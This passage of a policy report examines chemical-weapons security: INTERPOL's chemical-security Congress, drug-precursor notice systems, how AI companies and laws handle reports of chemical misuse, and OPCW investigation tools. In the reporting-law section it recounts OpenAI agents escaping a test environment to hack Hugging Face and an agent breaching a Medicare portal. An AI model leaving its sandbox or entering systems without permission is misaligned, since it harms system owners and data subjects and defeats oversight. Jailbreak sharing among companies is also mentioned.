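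American agencies used to have a larger role in running the Congress. In 2023, INTERPOL led it with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Canada's foreign ministry had joined them by May 2025. INTERPOL's *Global Partnerships against Chemical and Explosives terrorism* now lists only the Canadian ministry and the Pentagon agency as partners. If the FBI and CISA have left, the Congress has lost an agency that investigates plots in the United States and another that knows the country's chemical plants.

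Members of the Congress meet, hold webinars, exchange advice through an online platform called the Global Knowledge Hub and ask one another for technical help, but the Congress doesn't investigate cases. Global Partnership's *Chemical Security is a Global Responsibility* says these contacts have increased the number of Purple and Orange Notices and sped up their publication, though it gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since an officer who has met a counterpart in another country is more likely to send a warning. A rise in notices could also mean that there were more incidents to report.

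An American chemical company improved its transport procedures after the 2022 meeting in Marrakesh. Its staff had learned from other firms and seen an INTERPOL training film about weaknesses in the supply chain, also named *The Watchmaker*. At the same meeting, members proposed that shops report more suspicious activity, according to INTERPOL's *Chemical security experts call for multisector cooperation against terrorism*. The Congress later began work on a factsheet to help companies recognise suspicious transactions and requests for quotes.

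AI has been on the agenda since at least 2023, when INTERPOL opened its report on the Bangkok meeting with Urbina's molecule-generation experiment. The concerns had widened by the fifth meeting, in Amman in May 2025. INTERPOL's *Evolving threat of chemical weapons calls for united front* (2025) warned that non-state actors were already using AI to create propaganda and plan attacks, and described AI-assisted chemical synthesis and cyberattacks on chemical plants as potential threats.

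### What became of the Amman recommendations

The Amman meeting ended with seven recommendations, which Global Partnership's *The Evolving Threat of Chemical Weapons Calls for a United Front* sets out in full. Gulf News' *UAE joins INTERPOL Chemical Security Steering Committee, first in GCC* reports that the Congress's steering committee reviewed them in Abu Dhabi in October 2025 and prepared for an exercise involving several sectors. Europol and the OPCW both sit on the committee, whose members discussed AI and the need for harmonised lists of dangerous chemicals, according to the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI, 2025).

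| Recommendation, May 2025 | Follow-up by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strengthen regional networks | Organisers planned a pilot exchange between experts in one region for September 2025; INTERPOL now lists such exchanges among the Congress's activities |
| Build a central INTERPOL database of chemical incidents | Unclear whether it is running |
| Raise awareness of AI and other new technologies | INTERPOL held a webinar on AI and chemical security for 340 people in 2025; the steering committee discussed AI that October |
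| Keep an INTERPOL list of chemicals of concern | Steering committee members were still discussing the need for harmonised lists in October 2025; unclear whether INTERPOL has finished its own |
| Make more use of the academic and industry advisory groups | The academic group started in 2025 and the industry group in 2020; both advise the Congress |
| Widen the network | The United Arab Emirates became the first Gulf state on the steering committee; plenary attendance rose from 300–320 people in 2025 to 370 in 2026 |
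| Identify weaknesses and improve proposals for training and equipment | The Congress planned to do this with the Global Partnership; members can request technical help, but the results are unclear |

Progress has been clearest on the recommendations to hold meetings and widen membership. The database would probably help an investigation more. If thieves took the same unusual chemical from warehouses in three countries, each police force might treat its case as an ordinary burglary, but an analyst with all three reports could see a pattern.

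To help prevent attacks, the database would have to include attempted purchases and thefts as well as attacks themselves. Countries would also need to describe incidents in similar terms. Experts in Amman complained that national rules and standards for reporting hazardous chemicals differ, which makes cooperation harder and gives non-state actors gaps to exploit. For example, a supplier's refusal of an odd order might be reportable in one country but not officially recorded in another.

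INTERPOL's members have since paid more attention to AI in general. INTERPOL (2026) announced on 3 December that its General Assembly, meeting in Hong Kong with delegates from some 160 countries, had adopted resolutions that included action against AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism. The resolutions give INTERPOL's staff political backing for work on AI, including chemical cases if they choose to pursue them.

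### How the drug-precursor system works

Drug-control officials have spent decades on a similar problem. Many of the chemicals that traffickers need to make heroin, cocaine and synthetic drugs have large lawful markets, so governments can't ban them. A 1988 UN treaty against drug trafficking, which nearly every country has joined, requires governments to monitor trade in listed precursor chemicals, which now number about 50. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 independent experts in Vienna, oversees this monitoring and runs the two online systems that officials use day to day.

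**Pre-export notices.** An importing country can demand advance notice of any shipment of the more tightly controlled chemicals, and well over 100 governments have done so. The exporting country must then state the seller's and buyer's names and addresses, the chemical's name and quantity, and the expected point of entry and dispatch date. Since 2006 officials have sent these details through a website, PEN Online, which carries more than 30,000 notices a year.

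**Incident alerts.** Since 2012 officials have also used the Precursors Incident Communication System, or PICS, to tell one another about seizures, thefts, stopped shipments and secret laboratories. Police, customs officers and chemical regulators in more than 100 countries have access. Alerts can cover chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists, as well as equipment.

Companies can't log in to either system. They take part through their own government by applying for permits, keeping records of their customers and reporting suspicious orders. The treaty requires manufacturers, traders and retailers to make these reports. Reporting therefore depends heavily on sales clerks noticing when a new customer wants to pay in cash, can't explain what the chemical is for or doesn't care about the price.

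For example, suppose a trading company orders 20 tonnes of a listed chemical from a manufacturer in another country.

1. **The order.** The manufacturer asks what the chemical is for, and the trader says that it supplies paint makers. The manufacturer applies to its own government for permission to export.
2. **The notice.** An official in the exporting country enters the shipment in PEN Online and sets a date by which the importing country should reply.
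3. **The check.** An official in the importing country looks up the trader's permit and sends an inspector to its address. The inspector finds a rented room with no storage tanks, and no local paint maker has heard of the company.
4. **The objection.** The importing country objects through PEN Online, and the exporting country withholds permission. The chemical never leaves the factory. If police want to find the real buyers, the two governments can instead agree to let the shipment travel while officers follow it.
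5. **The alert.** An official describes the case on PICS, including the trader's name and the intended route. A colleague in a third country recognises the name from an order the month before.
6. **The investigation.** The three countries' police exchange evidence directly or through INTERPOL, and each opens its own case.

The check depends mostly on the visit in the third step, because PEN Online can show an official that an order exists but not whether the buyer has a real business. At a UN drugs commission meeting in November 2024, Mexico attributed its progress against chemical diversion to staff training, technology, and domestic and international cooperation, according to CND Blog's *CND Intersessional Session 4* (2024). If the importing country never answers a notice, the exporting country has to decide on its own whether to allow the shipment.

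When officials do check orders, they can stop large shipments. In a 2007 operation, authorities compared international orders for the cold-remedy ingredients used to make methamphetamine and stopped or suspended deals for roughly 50 tonnes. The drug trade continued, as traffickers moved to countries with weaker checks, bought chemicals domestically to avoid the notices, or switched to chemicals not yet on the lists.

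### Programme Global Shield

The World Customs Organization (WCO), which has more than 180 members, applies a looser version of the same idea to explosives. Its Programme Global Shield began as a six-month project in November 2010, partly because insurgents in Afghanistan were making roadside bombs from imported fertiliser. More than 60 countries joined at the start, along with INTERPOL and the UN drugs and crime office. The programme monitors 14 chemicals that are common in farming and industry but also sought by bomb-makers.

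Customs officers look for unusual shipments of these chemicals and report them to other participants through the WCO's secure messaging system. A shipment might attract attention if the buyer has no connection with farming, the quantity makes no sense for the destination or the papers describe the goods as something else. Participants seized tens of tonnes of chemicals in the first few years. Seizing fertiliser doesn't necessarily prevent a bombing, since some smugglers only want to avoid tax or an import ban.

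Global Shield is not based on a treaty. Governments don't have to announce shipments in advance or wait for anyone's consent before allowing an export. This made the programme quick to set up, and countries can join without changing their laws. It also makes participation easy to neglect once the officials who championed it move to other jobs.

Companies take part mainly when customs officers or police visit them, explain which chemicals bomb-makers want and ask them to report strange orders. Since 2021, the European Union has gone further by legally requiring businesses, including online marketplaces, to report suspicious transactions in explosives precursors within 24 hours of judging them suspicious. Such a rule covers purchases inside a single country, which Global Shield and the drug notices would both miss.

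The heads of the World Customs Organization (WCO) and INTERPOL met in Lyon in the summer of 2026 to look for further ways to strengthen their partnership, the WCO reports. Within a country, a case can depend on whether customs and police talk to each other, because a customs officer may see only a mislabelled drum and a detective may know only a suspect's name.

### Would this work for chemical-weapon precursors?

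Some of what countries need to share warnings already exists. The CWC's Schedules and the Australia Group's control lists name the main precursors, and every CWC member has a National Authority that could receive a notice. Customs officers can also identify many of the chemicals by their codes in computer records. Since 2017, the WCO's worldwide numbering system for goods has had separate codes for about 30 of the most heavily traded chemicals on the Schedules. Before that, many of them shared a code with harmless products.

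Under the CWC, when one member state sends another a Schedule 1 chemical, both must tell the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand. For Schedules 2 and 3, which contain most of the precursors in ordinary trade, governments report only annual totals, after the year has ended. A chemical may therefore have left port more than a year before the OPCW notices that two countries' figures don't match. Advance notice of each shipment would give officials a chance to act while the goods were still in a warehouse.

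Member states could start with a voluntary scheme for a few precursors that have modest lawful trade. Covering all of Schedule 3 would produce a flood of notices about routine deliveries to plastics and pesticide makers. Some governments would also see new paperwork as another restriction on their chemical industries, and such restrictions already cause resentment towards the Australia Group.

The drug system would be much less effective against a state programme, because it relies on the importing government to check the buyer and assumes that this government wants to stop diversion. A government secretly making chemical weapons would vouch for its own front company. Export licensing is better suited to this case because officials in the exporting country assess the customer themselves.

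Groups and individuals pose a different problem because they may need very little and may never import anything. A trafficker, by contrast, has to keep buying chemicals by the tonne to stay in business, so patterns build up and police who miss one shipment can still use it to find the next. Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals within Japan through companies it controlled, and no pre-export notice would have recorded those sales. For plots like that, requiring domestic suppliers to report suspicious orders, as the EU does for explosives precursors, would probably help more than a new international system for shipments.

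There are also far fewer chemical-weapon plots than drug deals. PICS users see enough real seizures to learn which routes and excuses traffickers favour. Investigators of chemical plots have only a handful of cases, spread over 30 years, to show them what a suspicious order looks like. A network devoted to chemical weapons might go years without a genuine alert, and its users would get out of the habit of using it. It seems more practical to add chemical-weapon precursors to a system that customs officers and regulators already use every day, provided governments agree to extend its legal scope.

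### Unlisted molecules and digital warnings

Traffickers' chemists have long evaded controls by repeatedly switching to unlisted close relatives of controlled precursors. In response, the INCB keeps a surveillance list of chemicals outside treaty control and asks companies to watch for them voluntarily. Parts of the list describe whole families of related chemicals, so a new member of a family can be suspicious from the day it is first made. In 2022 the INCB opened a simpler version of PEN Online where governments can announce shipments of unlisted chemicals. In March 2024 the UN drugs commission brought two groups of related precursors under treaty control, instead of waiting for each chemical to appear on the market.

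These measures shorten the delay, but most still begin with a seizure. Police find an unfamiliar powder, a laboratory identifies it, and an alert goes out. This works fairly well for drugs because a new precursor usually turns up repeatedly, but the first sample of a chemical weapon to reach a laboratory could come from a victim.

Describing chemicals by family looks like the most useful drug-control practice to copy. Specialists could use AI to predict which relatives of known precursors a plotter might want, then give suppliers software that checks orders against the whole family without displaying the list. This would protect the list better than sending it to every sales office, but the software would still miss an unfamiliar type of molecule.

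Digital signs of misuse fit less easily into these systems. A pre-export notice lists the seller, buyer, chemical, quantity and port. A warning from an AI company, which would normally reach this network through the police, might contain only an email address, payment card details and some worrying questions, so a customs officer could not use it to work out which container to open.

Police and customs can link the two kinds of information when they concern the same person or business. Suppose an AI company reports an account that belongs to a small trading firm, and police enter the firm's name in a shared alert system. A customs officer who later sees that name on an import form would have a reason to look more closely. False names would often prevent this match, but a delivery address is harder to fake because the buyer has to be able to get the goods.

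Such matching would require rules that the chemical networks haven't needed yet. PICS mostly concerns events that have already happened, such as a theft or a seizure, while a digital warning may concern someone who has only asked questions. If an innocent person's name stayed in an international police system, they could face years of trouble at borders. Each entry would need an expiry date, a note of how strong the evidence was, and a way for the country that supplied the entry to withdraw it everywhere at once.

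The Global Congress could use one of its exercises to test, at little cost, how far present arrangements fall short. The organisers could give police in one country a mock report from an AI company about a customer, and give a supplier in another country a mock order from that customer, then measure how long it took for anyone to connect the two.

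## How do AI companies and governments report chemical misuse of AI?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to tell the police about a customer who may be planning a chemical attack. New laws on AI incidents generally require a report only after someone has been harmed. The channels between governments are recent and mainly serve other purposes. Early warning therefore depends on a company's reviewers, who have to find a few dangerous users among a very large number of harmless ones.

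### From a flagged conversation to the police

Suppose a man spends several weeks asking ChatGPT about poisonous gases, the layout of a railway station and where individuals can buy laboratory chemicals. Thousands of people might innocently ask one of these questions, but few would ask all three. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company would handle his account.

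Automated systems check for misuse first. They include classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous, and reasoning models that can assess a longer exchange. OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or several separate ones. The company also responds to reports from users and other outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

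If the software flags the man's account, a trained employee reads the messages in context. The reviewer may dismiss the alert, decide that he has broken OpenAI's rules (which prohibit weapons development) or pass the case on for closer investigation. For a serious breach, OpenAI aims to close all the user's accounts immediately. The user can appeal, and most enforcement ends at this stage.

In the few cases that go further, investigators assess the risk against set criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

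That threshold suits a planned shooting better than a chemical plot. Someone who wants to make a toxic agent may spend months planning and buying supplies, which is when the police could most easily stop them. Developing a chemical weapon is already a crime at that stage in countries that have passed the laws the Chemical Weapons Convention requires, so the police might have grounds to investigate a case that the company doesn't consider urgent enough to report. OpenAI keeps some discretion by calling its criteria flexible, since a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack.

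OpenAI's commitment has become firmer. In an earlier statement, which Al-Sibai quoted in the magazine Futurism, the company said that it "may refer" imminent threats to law enforcement, but the April 2026 version omits "may". A mass shooting took place in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge between the two statements. oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion piece that relies on CBS News, says that OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's account in 2025 but did not tell the police because it judged that the case fell short of its standard. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologised to the town.

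A ban tells the user that the company has noticed them. They can then open an account with a competitor, and the first company can no longer see what they ask. This hardly matters with a spammer, but if a company bans a suspected poisoner without referring the case, the authorities may get no other warning. The police might sometimes prefer the company to leave the account open for a few days while they identify its owner, provided the model gives no useful help in the meantime.

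Police can also ask AI companies for information. Under its data-request policy, OpenAI gives user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Detectives who have found a suspect's garage laboratory should be able to use a court order to get the suspect's chats. Detectives outside the United States often have to send their request through the American government first, which can take months.

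Public accounts of a company finding a chemical plot and referring it to the police are rare, if any exist. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report has no category for chemical weapons. The cases that NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) takes from OpenAI's February report involve romance scams, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. There may be few chemical plots to report, or the police may ask companies to keep quiet about open investigations. Either way, outsiders can't judge how well the referral system works for chemical weapons. Companies could help by publishing a yearly count of chemical referrals, without details of the cases.

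### A billion users and ten plotters

Asking companies to report everything their filters catch would go badly, as simple arithmetic shows, even though the idea is tempting after Tumbler Ridge.

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Suppose that a billion people use one service, that ten of them are planning a chemical attack, and that the company's filter catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and they assume a filter more accurate than a real one is likely to be.

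- Plotters flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about ten.
- Harmless people flagged: 999,999,990 × 0.0001, or about 100,000.

The filter wrongly flags a tiny share of harmless users, but harmless users outnumber plotters by 100 million to one, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 is a plotter.

Human review raises the proportion of plotters among the people who remain under suspicion. The last row of the table shows the result if reviewers clear 99 per cent of the harmless people and mistakenly clear 10 per cent of the plotters.

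| Stage | Plotters | Harmless people | Chance that a given person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| After the filter | About 10 | About 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After human review | About 9 | About 1,000 | 1 in 110 |

At ten minutes a case, the review would take nearly 17,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about ten people. A large AI company can afford that. But real filters often judge individual conversations. If each user had ten conversations a week and the filter wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of them, it would produce a million false alarms a week. The company would need further automated checks before human review.

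If the company sent the police all 100,000 names without reviewing them, the 193 members of the CWC would receive an average of about 500 names each, and at least 183 of them would have no plotter to find. Many of the names would belong to toxicologists, safety testers and crime novelists, and some to people whose governments would welcome a pretext to arrest them.

If companies shared raw flags, a match between two of them would be useful evidence, but much weaker than if their filters made unrelated mistakes. With unrelated mistakes, if a billion people all used both companies' chatbots, both filters would flag nearly all the plotters and only about ten harmless people. But the mistakes would be related, because a toxicologist flagged by one filter would probably be flagged by the other.

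There is still a good argument for a lower referral threshold in chemical cases, provided a reviewer has found something beyond the questions themselves, such as an attempted purchase, a false identity or a stated grievance against a particular place. A one-in-110 chance doesn't justify an arrest, but it might justify a quiet check with local chemical suppliers. The police can only decide whether it does if the company sends its reasons with the name.

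### What companies tell one another

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared some safety information since March 2025 under an agreement that Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary. A later brief, Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), explains what it covers:

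- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which include abilities related to chemical weapons.

If the man asking about gases found a trick that made ChatGPT answer him, OpenAI could describe the trick to the other five companies. It could also warn them if a new model gave unusually good chemical advice. But the agreement does not clearly cover sharing his name and payment details if he simply asks, gets a refusal and tries another chatbot, because he has not broken into a model or manipulated one. The Forum does say members may share information about "potential threat actors", which might cover him if he had tried to get round the safeguards.

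Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to its May 2026 brief, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The brief credits this sharing with concrete safety improvements but gives no figures. The sharing seems most useful for fixing models, because a jailbreak that works for chemistry may work on several companies' products, and the first company to discover it can save the others from having to find it themselves.

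Governments don't take part yet, but the Forum is exploring how to include them and wants to add more AI companies. It also wants to keep voluntary sharing between companies separate from mandatory incident reporting, because it worries that companies would tell each other less about problems if doing so meant they also had to tell a regulator. For the same reason, it would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary.

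This is sensible for a jailbreak that nobody has used, but less so for a chemical plot, because the police need to know about a plot before it succeeds and the other five companies have no power to make arrests.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Misuse by a customer counts only if a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm. On a natural reading, the model must have given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical weapon, and the incident must have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage.

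The Tokyo underground attack, which killed or badly hurt dozens of people, might barely qualify under the law if it happened today with a chatbot's help. The poisoning of Sergei Skripal would not qualify, nor would a plot that police stopped in time. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, and a company might argue that this exclusion covers much of what its model said about an older agent.

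If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer faces a stricter deadline and must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it is not a general duty to warn about plots. It would cover an attacker who had struck once and might strike again.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials concluded the hack did not meet the threshold in that law, SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier and broader bill, which would have required reports within 72 hours of some incidents that raised the risk of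 a catastrophe, even if nobody had yet come to harm.

OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, likewise says California must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

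Members of the public can also submit reports through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. California may pass incident reports to its own agencies and the federal government, but the law lists no foreign recipients. If a California company's chatbot helped someone in Indonesia carry out a poisoning, the Indonesian police might learn of it only if the company or the US government chose to tell them.

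New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Once companies have enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, they will have 72 hours to report it to a new office in the state's financial regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, adds that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The short deadline will help investigators after an attack, but it won't help them stop a plot that is still under way.

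The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold for reporting. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A single death can count if it results directly or indirectly from an AI system, so a developer could have to report a case in which its chatbot helped someone poison one person. The code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, lists chemical weapons among the risks they must manage. Signatories have ten days to make an initial report on a death, and 15 on serious harm to someone's health, after learning that their model was involved. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the code and SB 53 both set deadlines according to severity.

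Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to requiring a warning. Companies that host users' content must promptly inform the police if they suspect that a crime threatening someone's life is likely to take place. If they can't tell which EU country is involved, they can inform Europol, the EU's police agency, or the authorities where they are based. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Confirming that it does would probably help prevent attacks more than any deadline in the AI incident laws.

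Companies also have agreements with government AI institutes. In 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their major models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. In 2025 the institutes told both companies about weaknesses they had found in the models' safeguards. These agreements are for testing models, and neither institute has police powers to act against a customer whom a company names.

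| Channel | Must a company report a chemical case? | How fast? | Can it cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to the police | Usually its own choice; EU law on hosting services may require it | OpenAI gives no deadline; "promptly" under the EU law | Yes, if the company contacts foreign police or national police pass it on |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No published deadline | Yes, within the member companies; governments are not included |
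| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, if a model contributed to death or serious harm; not a foiled plot | Under the code, 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health | Yes, from foreign companies to the AI Office and EU governments |
| California's SB 53 | Only after very large-scale harm | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident still threatens life | Only indirectly, through the federal government |
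| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only after very large-scale harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if the incident still threatens life | No foreign recipient named |
| US and UK institute agreements | No; they concern the testing of models | No fixed deadline for misuse | The institutes can compare findings about models |

### The Medicare breach

A 2026 incident in Australia shows that a report can be slow even when a company intends to make one. An OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The incident did not involve chemicals or a customer planning harm. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients'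 records.

An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face hack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which compiles press reports and OpenAI's own account. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

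OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice what its agent had done. It then waited nearly four more weeks while it investigated, because it wanted to give the agency a complete account. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The government was also slow. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that was checked once a day. Staff read it on 11 September, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

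Companies would probably discover a suspicious chat faster than OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, since they monitor customers' accounts continuously and OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing old activity. The delays after discovery could easily recur. A company that suspects a chemical plot will want to be sure before it accuses a customer, and its lawyers will want to check the wording. The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends deadlines that allow time for thorough analysis. That is reasonable for a report on why a safeguard failed, but the police need the customer's name and address first. The laws in California and New York both let a company file a short report and amend it later, which seems the right model for warnings about chemical plots too.

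Company staff also need to know whom to contact. In many countries, it isn't obvious whether a chemical warning should go to the local police, the intelligence service or the CWC National Authority. Governments could, at little cost, name an office to take these warnings and staff its phone line at night.

### Channels between governments

Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Kenya, but not China. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods, and the network has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation. The network could help several governments learn that a new model gives dangerous chemical advice, but it has no system for passing on reports about individual users, and most institutes would have no legal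 power to act on such reports.

Its technical work may still matter to countries outside it. The United Nations panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. Police in such a country might be unable to tell from a chatbot transcript whether the model had given its user real help or plausible nonsense. An institute that had tested the model could advise them if asked.

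Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a link between those two governments is especially valuable. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after the two presidents met again in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

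It isn't clear what counts as an incident for the new channel, how quickly either side must reply or whether misuse by a private customer qualifies. An ordinary criminal case would probably still go through the police. The channel could be more useful if an attack in one country appeared to involve a model from the other and each government suspected the other of involvement. Quickly sharing what the company's records showed might then prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Neither side is likely to share much about its own models' vulnerabilities.

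Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, from The Next Web, reports that the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines, so a company could take as long as OpenAI did in Australia and still keep its promise.

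The Call gives the signatories a reason to agree on contact points and a standard form for alerts. They could also decide that a credible chemical plot counts as a serious incident before anyone is hurt, which would fill a gap in the laws. If they don't, each company will probably apply its own definition, and several of those definitions will resemble California's.

### Privacy, competition and dangerous details

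Many people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. Al-Sibai describes the angry reaction when OpenAI first disclosed that it might report conversations to the police. Privacy law also limits what companies may hand over, especially in Europe.

The law allows more disclosure in an emergency. American law lets communications companies disclose messages without a court order if they believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires it, and OpenAI's policy uses much the same test. European data-protection law allows companies to use personal data to protect someone's life. Cases are harder when a user has asked worrying questions over several weeks but nobody can say that an attack is close. Reviewers can reduce the intrusion by sending only the relevant messages and recording why they sent them. The police could agree to delete the report if their checks find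 nothing. People who object to any reading of private conversations would still object, but companies already scan conversations to enforce their own rules.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rival companies that exchange customers' names and agree whom to refuse could be sued for acting as a cartel, even if their motives are good. To reduce this risk, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits what members share and how they may use it. For example, a member may use the information to improve its detection systems but not to plan its marketing. A company that receives a warning about a customer can also decide for itself what to do about the account, which is legally safer than a joint blacklist. Governments could remove most of the remaining doubt with a narrow legal exemption, like the one the United States created in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber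 threats.

Reports can also spread dangerous information. If a model has given a customer detailed chemical instructions, a full transcript is dangerous, and every office that receives a copy can leak it. A working jailbreak is hazardous for the same reason. But most recipients don't need these details. Police can start with the person's identity, the type of chemical and the reason for concern, while the company preserves the transcript for a specialist to examine. California's SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement" of an incident and exempts the reports from the state's public-records law.

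Misuse of downloadable models is harder to detect and report, because their developers have no conversations to review. More reporting by companies may encourage careful plotters to switch to these models. Some plotters will keep using hosted services because they are convenient and because people planning crimes are often careless, as the Las Vegas bomber's use of ChatGPT suggests. The first outsider to notice those who switch will be someone who sells them a chemical, rents them a room or lives next door.

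## Who investigates and responds when chemical weapons are suspected?

Police can usually investigate a suspected poisoner in their own country without asking anyone abroad. When the suspect is a government, the OPCW has to wait for a member state to make a request, and in practice it has also needed permission from the country its inspectors want to enter. It has produced strong chemical evidence but has often taken years to say who was responsible. Neither the OPCW nor the UN can order an AI company to hand over a customer's conversations, so most digital evidence will have to come through national police.

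### The available tools

Governments can start with a written question and go as far as asking the UN Security Council to act. The table lists their tools roughly from least to most intrusive. Its deadlines come from *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention and from *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, a part of the treaty's verification rules.

| Tool | Who has to agree | Time allowed | Can it name those responsible? |
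|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any member state can ask; the suspected state writes the answer | 10 days to answer | No |
| Technical assistance | The state that wants help | No fixed limit | Usually not; it supports that state's own inquiry |
| Fact-finding mission | In Syria, the government consented | No fixed limit | No |
| Challenge inspection | Any member state can ask; 31 of the Council's 41 members would have to vote to stop it | Inspectors can arrive 12 hours after giving notice | It can help show whether the inspected state broke the treaty |
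| Investigation of alleged use | A member state has to ask | Final report within 30 days of the team's return | Sometimes, depending on the kind of request |
| Attribution team | A vote of the member states, so far only for Syria | No fixed limit | Yes |
| Referral to the UN | The Council or the full membership; permanent members of the Security Council can then veto action | No fixed limit | The UN can set up its own inquiry |

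### Clarification: Sudan

A clarification request obliges a government to explain a suspicious situation. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the suspected state has 10 days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the requesting country can demand further clarification, and the Council may have the Director-General assemble experts to examine the available information. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the requesting country can request a special session of all member states.

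In April 2025, the United States announced its finding that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during the country's civil war. In a *Note Verbale* (2025) dated 4 June, Mauritania asked the OPCW's Executive Council to consider such reports under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chad and Benin also sought clarification that year, according to allAfrica's *African Human Rights Commission Urges Further Probe*. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told the Council in March 2026 that the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more.

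Sudan set up its own committee, whose interim report in July 2026 found no evidence of chemical weapons in the places it had examined. The United States replied that a domestic inquiry can't replace independent verification and that Sudan should give the OPCW full access (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). Sudan said it had invited American experts to investigate and received no answer. The treaty sets a deadline for a government to answer, but the answer doesn't have to resolve the matter. In September, 15 months after Mauritania's note, the OPCW told The National (2026) that the clarification process was still under way.

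Sudan has been a member of the Council that is considering the allegations. It will lose its seat in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Sudan's loss may add to the diplomatic pressure, even though Rwanda is losing its seat at the same time, but it won't get inspectors into the country.

### Technical assistance: Salisbury and Ukraine

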